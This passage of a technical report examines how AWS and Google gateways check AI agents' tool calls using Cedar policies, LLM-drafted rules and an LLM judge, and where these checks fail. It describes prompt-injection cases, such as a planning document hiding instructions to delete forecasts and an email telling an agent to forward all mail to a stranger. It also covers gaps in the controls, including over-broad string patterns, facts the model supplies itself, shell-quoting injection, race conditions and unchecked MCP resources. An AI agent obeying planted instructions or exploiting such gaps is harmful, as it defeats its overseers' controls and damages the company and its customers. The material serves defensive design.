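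The system is also a weaker barrier than NOMOS. It sends a faulty plan back to the assistant for a limited number of revisions, and if definite errors remain, it requests one more. In the published algorithm, that last version goes ahead without another check. A company that needed a guarantee would have to add a final check that blocks any plan that still has errors.

### How AWS drafts Cedar policies

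AWS made a similar translation service generally available in March 2026 (AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026)). For example, an administrator might write that the user "refund-agent" may process refunds of less than 500 dollars. A language model drafts a Cedar policy from this sentence, and the service checks the draft against a schema made from the descriptions of the agent's tools. A draft that names a nonexistent tool or argument fails this check.

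Drafts that pass go to the Cedar analysis tools, which look for policies that allow everything, deny everything or can never apply. In one of AWS's examples, a discount policy applies if the quantity is at least 100 or below 100. This covers every order, so the policy permits every discount. The service uses such findings to guide the model's corrections. AWS reports that this loop makes the policies significantly more accurate but gives no figures.

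By default, AWS refuses to create a policy if the analysis finds a problem, but an administrator can tell it to ignore all findings. AWS also lets teams log a policy's decisions without enforcing them, so they can see what the policy would block.

Some suggested wordings reintroduce the problems of string rules. AWS's guide lists "when the email contains @example.com" as a good condition. A literal translation into Cedar is `like "*@example.com*"`, which also matches an address at `example.com.badguy.com`. The schema check would accept the policy because an email address is a string, and the analysis would not flag it because the policy allows some requests and denies others.

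### Turning a bank's manual into Dogwood

AWS later extended the service to Dogwood, whose rules can refer to earlier calls. The service splits a document into single requirements and sets aside those that Dogwood can't express. A model translates the rest, and Dogwood's software checks the grammar and names in each policy. If a policy fails, the model gets the error messages and tries again, up to a fixed number of times.

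AWS gives several examples of requirements that the service should set aside:

- An agent should act in the customer's best financial interest. This isn't a condition on any particular action.
- An agent should remove Social Security numbers before storing a note. Dogwood can block the note but can't edit it.
- An agent shouldn't make wire transfers on weekends or bank holidays. Dogwood has no calendar of weekdays or holidays.
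- A customer may make at most ten transfers a day across all sessions. Dogwood's rules cover one session at a time.

Setting aside rules that don't translate well is safer than forcing a translation, because the model might produce a valid policy that enforces a different rule. The company then knows it needs another control for the rules set aside.

The remaining rules may leave out details that the model has to fill in. One rule in AWS's example limits the amount "transferred" in 12 hours to 50,000 dollars but doesn't mention failed transfers. The generated policy counts every attempt, which AWS considers safer for a limit. If that includes blocked attempts, as AWS describes, one mistaken request for 60,000 dollars would stop all transfers in that session for the next 12 hours. A bank might prefer this policy, but the bank should decide.

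Another rule forbids a transfer unless the agent has verified the caller's identity in the last 15 minutes. The service turned it into a permit that applies after a successful verification. As with the private bank's trading limits, the agent could skip verification if another permit covered the transfer, so a forbid would be safer.

### Can verification make a generated policy trustworthy?

Sondera (2026), a company that sells a competing system, advertises "formally verified rules" and says a theorem prover checks every one. In its test on a benchmark for medical agents, the rules blocked all 99 attempts to make an unsafe change. According to Yu and colleagues, Sondera's method runs Cedar's analyser, which checks, among other things, for policies that conflict or have no effect.

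Such checks are valuable but, as with hand-written Cedar policies, they can't compare a policy with what its author intended. If a model misreads a limit of 500 dollars as 5,000, the policy `amount < 5000` would still pass the schema check and the analyses that detect policies allowing everything or nothing. To find the error, the software needs a separate representation of the author's intent.

A few examples can serve this purpose. For the rule "refunds of 500 dollars or less", a manager could say the policy should permit refunds of 499 and 500 dollars and block one of 501. These examples would catch both the misread limit and AWS's mistake of writing `amount < 500`. They are easy to write because the manager doesn't need to know Cedar. However, each example tests only one case, so the manager has to think of the cases most likely to go wrong.

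Recorded tool calls can supply test cases that nobody thought to write. While developing NOMOS, Yu and colleagues compiled a telecom policy that required agents to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment. The model reversed the rule, so it blocked payment requests when a bill was overdue, which is the only time an agent should send one. The reversed rule passed every check against the schemas, but it blocked 47 of 49 payment requests when the researchers applied it to recordings of successful conversations. The same condition was correct for a tool that restores phone lines, and it blocked none of that tool's 44 calls.

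NOMOS flags a rule for a tool if the rule would have blocked at least 90% of recorded calls to that tool. This threshold catches a reversed rule but can miss one that is only slightly too broad, and it didn't flag the basic-economy rule. Replay also can't reveal a dangerous permission that no agent has used yet. Greenlight, a newer AWS service, shows teams which recorded calls a proposed change would block and leaves them to decide whether to accept it (Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026)).

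Analysis and replay may both miss a clause that never became a rule. NOMOS produced proposals from only six of the eight sections of the airline policy and eight of the twelve in the retail policy. Of the 40 violations that remained in retail, 21 were of two clauses missing from the compiled rules, including one about where the agent may send a refund. To find such gaps, someone has to check every requirement in the document against the rules.

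AWS returns each Dogwood policy with the sentence it came from and leaves the final judgement to the document's owner, because validation "doesn't confirm that the policy says what its author meant". Comparing the two should reveal a wrong number or a reversed condition. It probably wouldn't reveal the basic-economy mistake, because that rule matches its sentence exactly and the exception is in another clause. To catch it, a reviewer would need to read the related clauses too, or test the rule on a customer who wants only a better seat.

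## Formal checks in deployed agent products

AWS and Google both sell gateways that check an agent's tool calls before they run. AWS's gateway, part of Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, uses Cedar and Dogwood policies, while Google's newest check uses a model to judge the calls.

### One refund through AgentCore Gateway

AgentCore Gateway sits between an agent and the tools it calls. AWS's *Policy Overview* follows a refund of 450 dollars through it.

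1. The agent sends the gateway a tool call and a token. The user's login system issued the token, which lists facts about the user and has a digital signature that reveals any change.
2. The gateway builds a Cedar request from the token and the call.
3. Cedar evaluates the policies. One permits refunds if the username is `refund-agent` and the amount is below 500 dollars. Both conditions are true and no forbid applies, so Cedar allows the request.
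4. The gateway runs the refund tool and returns the result to the agent.

| Part of the Cedar request | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | `user-123`, with the username `refund-agent` | the signed token |
| Action | the refund tool | the model's tool call |
| Resource | the refund gateway | the gateway itself |
| Context | order `12345`, amount `450` | the model's tool call |

If the agent requested 600 dollars, the permit wouldn't apply and the refund tool wouldn't run. In a sample refusal from AWS's *Use an AgentCore Gateway with Policy in AgentCore*, the agent receives an error message saying that no policy applies and that the gateway denies such requests by default.

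The Cedar policy for Maya's refund desk compared the refund with `resource.paid`, the price the customer paid. An AgentCore administrator can't write that comparison in Cedar, because the resource in this request is the gateway rather than the order, and AWS's *Schema constraints* rules out new entity types and custom attributes. The policy receives the order only as a number in the tool call. The shop could put the price check in the refund tool, or perhaps use a Dogwood rule that refers to an earlier lookup of the order.

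A policy can also give a false sense of security if it relies on facts that the model supplies. One of AWS's examples forbids refunds more than 90 days after the order date, but it takes the date from the tool call's arguments. If the model gave a recent date for an old order, the refund would go through unless the tool looked up the real date. A sample discount policy excludes limited editions, but the model supplies the list of product types and could leave limited editions out. The policy also checks the customer's tier, which is safer because it comes from the token.

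In the Cedar schema that the gateway generates, an argument declared as an integer becomes a whole number, and one declared as a `number` becomes a decimal. The `<` operator doesn't work on decimals, so the condition `amount < 500` works only if the developer declared the amount as an integer.

Programs that log in through AWS's own identity system have no token claims for a policy to check, so AWS tells administrators to match the caller's identifier against a string pattern instead. An overly broad pattern such as `like "*refund-agent*"` would also accept a caller named `test-refund-agent-2`.

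### Hiding tools that an agent can't use

Before an agent calls a tool, it usually asks the gateway for a list of the tools available. The gateway knows who is asking but not what arguments a later call might contain. It handles this with partial evaluation, which means working out as much of a policy as the known facts allow. The refund policy's condition is, in simplified form:

```
username == "refund-agent" && amount < 500
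```

For the user `refund-agent`, the first half of the condition is true, so only `amount < 500` remains to be checked. Some refunds would satisfy that, so the gateway lists the tool. For `warehouse-agent`, the first half is false, so the condition fails for any amount. The gateway leaves the refund tool off that user's list unless another policy permits it.

Hiding tools from an agent mainly keeps it from making plans that rely on actions the gateway would refuse. AWS says hiding them removes a whole class of risk, because an agent can't try to use a tool it doesn't know exists. This claim is too strong, because an agent could guess a tool's name or find it in a malicious email. The protection comes from the separate check when the agent calls a tool.

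ToolHive, a product from the software company Stacklok, also uses Cedar and filters its lists in a similar way. Stacklok's *Cedar policies* includes a sample policy meant to limit access by country:

```
principal.claim_location in ["US", "Canada", "Mexico"]
```

Cedar's `in` operator doesn't work on text, so the condition would produce an error and the policy would never allow anything. The correct form uses `contains`.

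### Scripts in place of shell commands

A gateway can check the arguments of a refund more easily than those of a shell command, which may contain a whole program. In May 2026, AWS released Trusted Remote Execution, or Rex, an open-source program that lets agents work on a computer through scripts instead of shell commands. The agent writes the scripts in Rhai, a small programming language with no built-in access to files, networks or other programs. According to AWS's *Introducing Trusted Remote Execution*, a script can reach these only through functions that Rex provides. Rex checks each call to these functions against a Cedar policy before carrying out the operation.

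In AWS's example, a script writes a short message to a file and then reads it back:

```
write("/tmp/hello.txt", "Hello from Rex!");
cat("/tmp/hello.txt")
```

The policy permits opening and reading files but not creating or writing them. Rex stops at the first line without creating the file and returns an error that identifies the file and the forbidden operation. After the owner adds the two missing actions to the policy, the same script runs to the end.

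Rex checks each operation when the script requests it, so Rex doesn't have to predict what the script will do. A script can build a file name from pieces or choose one in a loop, but the name is complete by the time the script tries to open the file.

A formal rule can also be more precise than a string pattern. A sample policy from the Trusted Remote Execution project permits reading only where `resource in file_system::Dir::"/tmp/rex"`, which tests whether the file is inside that folder. A string rule that accepted any path beginning with `/tmp/rex` would also accept `/tmp/rex-private/notes.txt`, which is in a different folder.

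The same sample shows how easily text can bypass a formal check. The computer's owner sets the policy, and a caller sends only the script. To save the script to a file, the sample pastes it between single quotation marks in a shell command. Unless other software cleans the script first, a single quotation mark inside it would end the quoted text, and the shell would run whatever came next without Rex checking it. This weakness is in the sample setup and is not a reported flaw in Rex. SQLCheck was built to stop the same injection problem.

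Rex suits an agent that reads logs, checks disk space or restarts services. According to Help Net Security's *AWS open sources Trusted Remote Execution to control what AI agents touch*, its functions cover files, networking, processes and system information. This would be too narrow for a coding agent that needs to run compilers and test programs. Rex also checks each operation separately, so if a policy permits both reading customer logs and sending data to an outside address, a script can read the logs and then send them there.

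### Why an open file is safer than its name

The operating system looks up a path name such as `/tmp/rex/report.txt` again each time a program uses it. An attacker who can change the folder may therefore switch the file after a program has checked the name but before it reads the contents. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. CIRCL's *Time-of-check Time-of-use (TOCTOU) Race Condition* lists 1,219 reported vulnerabilities of this kind.

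A file descriptor is a number that the operating system gives to a program that opens a file, and it keeps referring to that file whatever later happens to the file's name. The table compares the two methods when an attacker replaces the file with a symbolic link to a private file.

| Step | Using the path name | Using a descriptor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The program checks that the path leads to a permitted file | The program opens the path, receives descriptor 7 and checks which file it refers to |
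| 2 | The attacker replaces the file with a link to a private file | The attacker replaces the file with a link to a private file |
| 3 | The program opens the path, follows the link and reads the private file | The program reads from descriptor 7, which still refers to the permitted file |

If the attacker made the swap before step 1, descriptor 7 would refer to the private file and the check would reject it. Finding a path's canonical form doesn't give the same protection. MITRE's corrected Java program found a file's real location but returned it as text, so an attacker could still change what was at that location before another part of the program opened it.

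Help Net Security reports that Rex uses file descriptors instead of paths "where possible", which reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. Even with a descriptor, another program can still change the file's contents after the check.

### AWS Greenlight

Greenlight, which AWS released as a preview in December 2026, helps companies write, check and update their agents' policies. It starts by denying access to all tools and network destinations. A team decides which connections to allow. The team also chooses source material, such as procedures, security standards and logs of earlier tool calls, and a language model drafts policies from it.

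Greenlight then uses automated reasoning, the same general approach as Cedar's analysis tools, to look for conflicting rules and for routes to resources that the agent shouldn't reach. If a support team tests a proposed ban on sending attachments against recorded calls, it might learn that the ban would have blocked every return label sent last month.

Help Net Security reports that Greenlight sends approved policies to AgentCore Gateway or to Strands Box, an open-source sandbox for agents. Both enforce the policies outside the agent's own software, so the agent can't edit them. Greenlight can later analyze records of the agent's activity and suggest policy changes, but a person has to approve them. This approval matters because the records may include mistakes. If an agent has often refunded customers without checking their orders, a rule drawn from its records might permit such refunds.

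AWS's descriptions of what Greenlight proves differ in strength. ITWeb's *AWS creates gateway to 'trust' AI agents* quotes AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, as saying that the logic leaves "no chance of misinterpretation". Shawn Bice of AWS was more careful. He told the Czech magazine Computertrends, in *AWS Greenlight staví matematické zábrany kolem agentů s umělou inteligencí*, that a proof covers only the policies and the system that the customer has specified and modelled. He called Greenlight one tool among several and declined to give a general estimate of how long a company would need to turn its policies into rules. Greenlight can find a conflict between the legal and finance departments' rules, but people have to settle it.

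Bice's account fits better with the limits of Cedar's proofs and with the translation errors in NOMOS.

Garman also argued that an agent that makes an error in 0.1% of steps will complete a 1,000-step task only about 35% of the time. The figure is closer to 37% (0.999 to the power of 1,000) if the errors are independent and any one of them ruins the task. Small error rates therefore matter in long tasks, but it doesn't follow that Greenlight would fix them. Greenlight blocks only errors that break a rule, so it would not stop a permitted refund to the wrong customer. When it does block a bad step, the agent still has to find a good one to complete the task.

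A gateway could enforce only part of Bice's suggested rule that an airline never leave a passenger stranded. It could block an agent from cancelling a flight before booking another, if someone defined "stranded" in those terms. But it couldn't make the agent book a new flight if weather cancelled the old one.

### A judge that reads the rules in plain language

Google's semantic governance policies, available as a preview since November 2026, let an administrator write a rule in English, which a language model reads each time the agent proposes a tool call. The rule is not translated into a formal language. According to Google Cloud, every call has to pass two checks, one against what the user asked for and one against the company's rules.

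Google's gateway intercepts the model's response before it reaches the agent. It sends the proposed call, the rules, the list of tools and the conversation to the judge. If the judge refuses, the gateway replaces the call with a denial message that includes a reason the agent can pass on to the user.

Help Net Security's *Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call* recounts Google's example of an agent for a finance team. Its only policy says that unreleased quarterly results may go only to the company's own addresses until the company publishes them. The judge makes three decisions:

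- It allows an email with the results to the company's controller.
- It denies an email to an outside investor with a copy to a personal Gmail address.
- It denies the deletion of draft forecasts after the agent reads a planning document with hidden instructions to delete them. The user never asked for this.

A Cedar policy could check the recipients' addresses, but it couldn't recognise unreleased results in the body of an email. It could forbid all outside email, but that would also block harmless messages such as lunch invitations. FIDES, which labels data by its source, could be more selective, but only if someone had labelled the results as confidential and the agent's software kept track of the labels. The judge doesn't need labels or tracking, and it can handle results that a person typed into the conversation.

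Checking whether a call fits the user's request is also hard to do with fixed rules. AgentCore's token proves that an agent is working for Maya, but not that Maya wanted a particular call. If she asks for a summary of her calendar and the agent tries to send an email, the judge can detect the mismatch. Sapien handles this by generating a new formal policy for each request, which makes tasks slower.

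The comparison is easy when the user's request is specific. In another example from Google Cloud, Jordan tells an agent to read new emails each morning and "process what you can". Sasha sends a message telling the agent to forward every incoming email to a stranger without alerting Jordan. The judge should refuse this, but Jordan's request is so broad that a less obvious instruction, such as forwarding one invoice to a new address, would be much harder to assess.

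Deepti Sehrawat, a Google engineer quoted by Help Net Security, warns that verdicts "may vary" because they come from a language model. She recommends reviewing them in a trial mode before enforcing them, and using other controls too. The judge also needs the relevant facts in its input. For example, if a policy depends on the date when the company publishes its results, the agent's instructions should contain that date, and someone has to update them when it changes.

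The judge reads the conversation, which may include material from an attacker, such as a document with text addressed to the judge as well as to the agent. Sapien reduces this danger by showing its judges only the texts they need to compare. Google's judge gets more context, which probably helps it understand the user's request but also gives an attacker more ways to influence it.

The finance policy applies "regardless of NDAs, urgency, or the requester's seniority", presumably so that nobody can talk the judge into an exception. A fixed check on the recipient's address doesn't need this clause, because the requester's arguments can't change its result.

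Some of Google's sample rules, such as one that allows refunds only up to $80, would work better as formal policies. A formal policy can compare the numbers without using any tokens, and it always gives the same result for the same amount.

### Combining fixed checks with a judge

A company can require a call to pass both kinds of check. Google applies fixed access rules at the same gateway as its semantic policies, so an administrator can limit which services an agent reaches and leave the judge to consider how it uses them. Suppose the finance team wants to control its agent's emails and refunds. It could divide the work like this:

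| Rule | Fixed check | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds must be under 500 dollars | compares the amount | not needed |
| Only the finance team may read draft results | checks the user's identity | not needed |
| Outsiders may not receive unreleased results | identifies outside recipients | decides whether the email contains such results |
| The agent may do only what the user asked | limits the tools and recipients | compares the call with the request |

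If every call has to pass both checks, the judge can only narrow what the fixed check permits. Even if a malicious email manipulates the judge, the judge can't approve a refund of 5,000 dollars when that exceeds the fixed check's limit. Requiring both checks also blocks more legitimate calls. If the fixed check wrongly blocks 1% of them and the judge wrongly blocks 2%, the two together block between 2% and 3%, depending on how often they make the same mistake. If approval from either check were enough, fewer legitimate calls would be blocked, but the judge could override the limit.

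AWS has put a model's output inside its formal policies. Since June 2026, AgentCore policies have been able to use results from Bedrock Guardrails, a set of detectors for prompt injection, harmful content and sensitive information. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026) says that the detectors can examine both the inputs of calls and the outputs of permitted actions. According to AWS's *Policy authoring guide*, one policy can combine a detector's score with the user's identity, the arguments and the history of the session. In simplified notation, a refund rule might read:

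```
permit issue_refund
  when user is on the refund desk
  and  amount < 500
  and  prompt_attack_score is low
```

The policy always makes the same decision from the same score, but the score comes from a detector that can be wrong. The rule's 500-dollar limit is therefore more reliable than its last line, which depends on the score.

These detectors check for general problems, such as text that looks like an attack, so they don't replace Google's judge, which applies a company's own rules. A company could combine the judge with a fixed policy that determines when to call it, and give the judge a narrow question. For example, the policy could allow internal email immediately, refuse attachments over a certain size, and send only the remaining outside email to the judge, which would also save tokens.

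### Actions the gateway never checks

A gateway can check only the traffic that passes through it, so a shop has to keep payment passwords away from its agent and block other network routes. When the agent runs inside Strands Box, Greenlight helps block those routes because it bans network destinations by default.

The Model Context Protocol lets a server offer tools, resources (files and other data for the model to read) and prompts (ready-made instructions). AWS says that AgentCore's gateway allows resources and prompts regardless of its policies. A rule that blocks the tool `read_customer_file` therefore doesn't stop an agent from reading the file if a server also offers it as a resource. Stacklok's ToolHive applies its Cedar policies to tools, resources and prompts.

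Google's judge doesn't evaluate streamed responses, which a model sends piece by piece while still writing, and Google Cloud's *Configure semantic governance policies* requires agents to call their models without streaming. It also limits the policies to agents deployed with a suitable identity and a connection to the gateway. Developers have to redeploy older agents that lack them.

A string rule determines which model calls reach the judge. Google's sample configuration looks for strings in the request's address, such as `/v1/messages` for Anthropic's models and `/chat/completions` for OpenAI's, and skips one type of message. Google tells administrators to make sure the rule covers every interface their agents use. If they miss one, its calls presumably go ahead without a verdict, as with any incomplete denylist. The sample also sets `failOpen: false`, so the gateway blocks calls if it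 can't reach the judge.

Even when formal checks cover every action, an agent can cause harm through actions they permit. The AWS policy in the 450-dollar example checks the username and the amount but not whether order 12345 arrived broken or belongs to the customer who is complaining. An agent that misread the order number could refund the wrong customer, and the gateway would record the refund as correctly allowed under the policy.

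Policies also need regular work as the business changes. When a shop adds a tool, AgentCore blocks it until someone writes a permit. According to AWS's *Policy create and update*, AWS can check a new policy for conflicts with every existing policy and against the schemas of every gateway that shares those policies. The schema check runs even if an administrator has turned off the conflict check. Neither check would detect that the refund limit should have risen to 600 dollars in January.

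Large companies may also reach limits on the number of policies. AWS allows 1,000 in one engine, the component that stores and evaluates them. LoanLogics, a mortgage software company that plans to use Greenlight, wants its agents to follow thousands of policies from government agencies, investors and banks. One policy document may need many Cedar rules, and several documents may share a single rule, so the company would have to work out how many engines it needs and how to keep them consistent.

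### What the vendors have measured

Most performance claims for these products come from the companies that sell them. Amazon says AgentCore checks policies "in milliseconds". This is plausible because Cedar's designers measured much shorter times for single decisions, but Amazon gives no test conditions. TechRadar's *'It's truly unlike anything else out there today'* quotes AWS as saying that Greenlight's accuracy makes agents trustworthy even for high-stakes tasks, but includes no accuracy figure. The companies AWS names as users, including Delta Air Lines, have so far described plans instead of results.

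AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) advertises "up to 99% accuracy" at detecting correct answers from language models. That figure is a maximum, and some results were lower. This product compares the text of an answer with a company's policy, so the figure doesn't measure whether a gateway makes the right decision about a tool call.

The announcements and guides for AgentCore's policies, Rex, Greenlight and Google's semantic policies give no rates of false allows or false blocks. These rates would be the most useful fact about Google's judge. Independent researchers could measure them by giving the judge calls that people had already labelled as permitted or forbidden. They would need to repeat each call, because the verdict might change between runs.

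For a Cedar gateway, the same test would mostly measure the quality of its policies. Cedar will almost always apply a policy as written, so nearly every wrong decision would come from a badly written rule or a wrong fact given to Cedar. The error rate at one company would therefore be a poor guide to the rate at another company with different rules.

Companies can collect some of this evidence themselves. AWS and Google both let them record decisions without enforcing them, and Google Cloud's *Govern your agents* describes a report of the calls that the rules would have blocked. Staff can count the false blocks in such a report. They will learn much less about false allows, because a week of ordinary work may contain no attacks, and a list of blocked calls leaves out any dangerous call that the rules permit. To find false allows, a company has to run its own test attacks and check which ones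 the rules permit.
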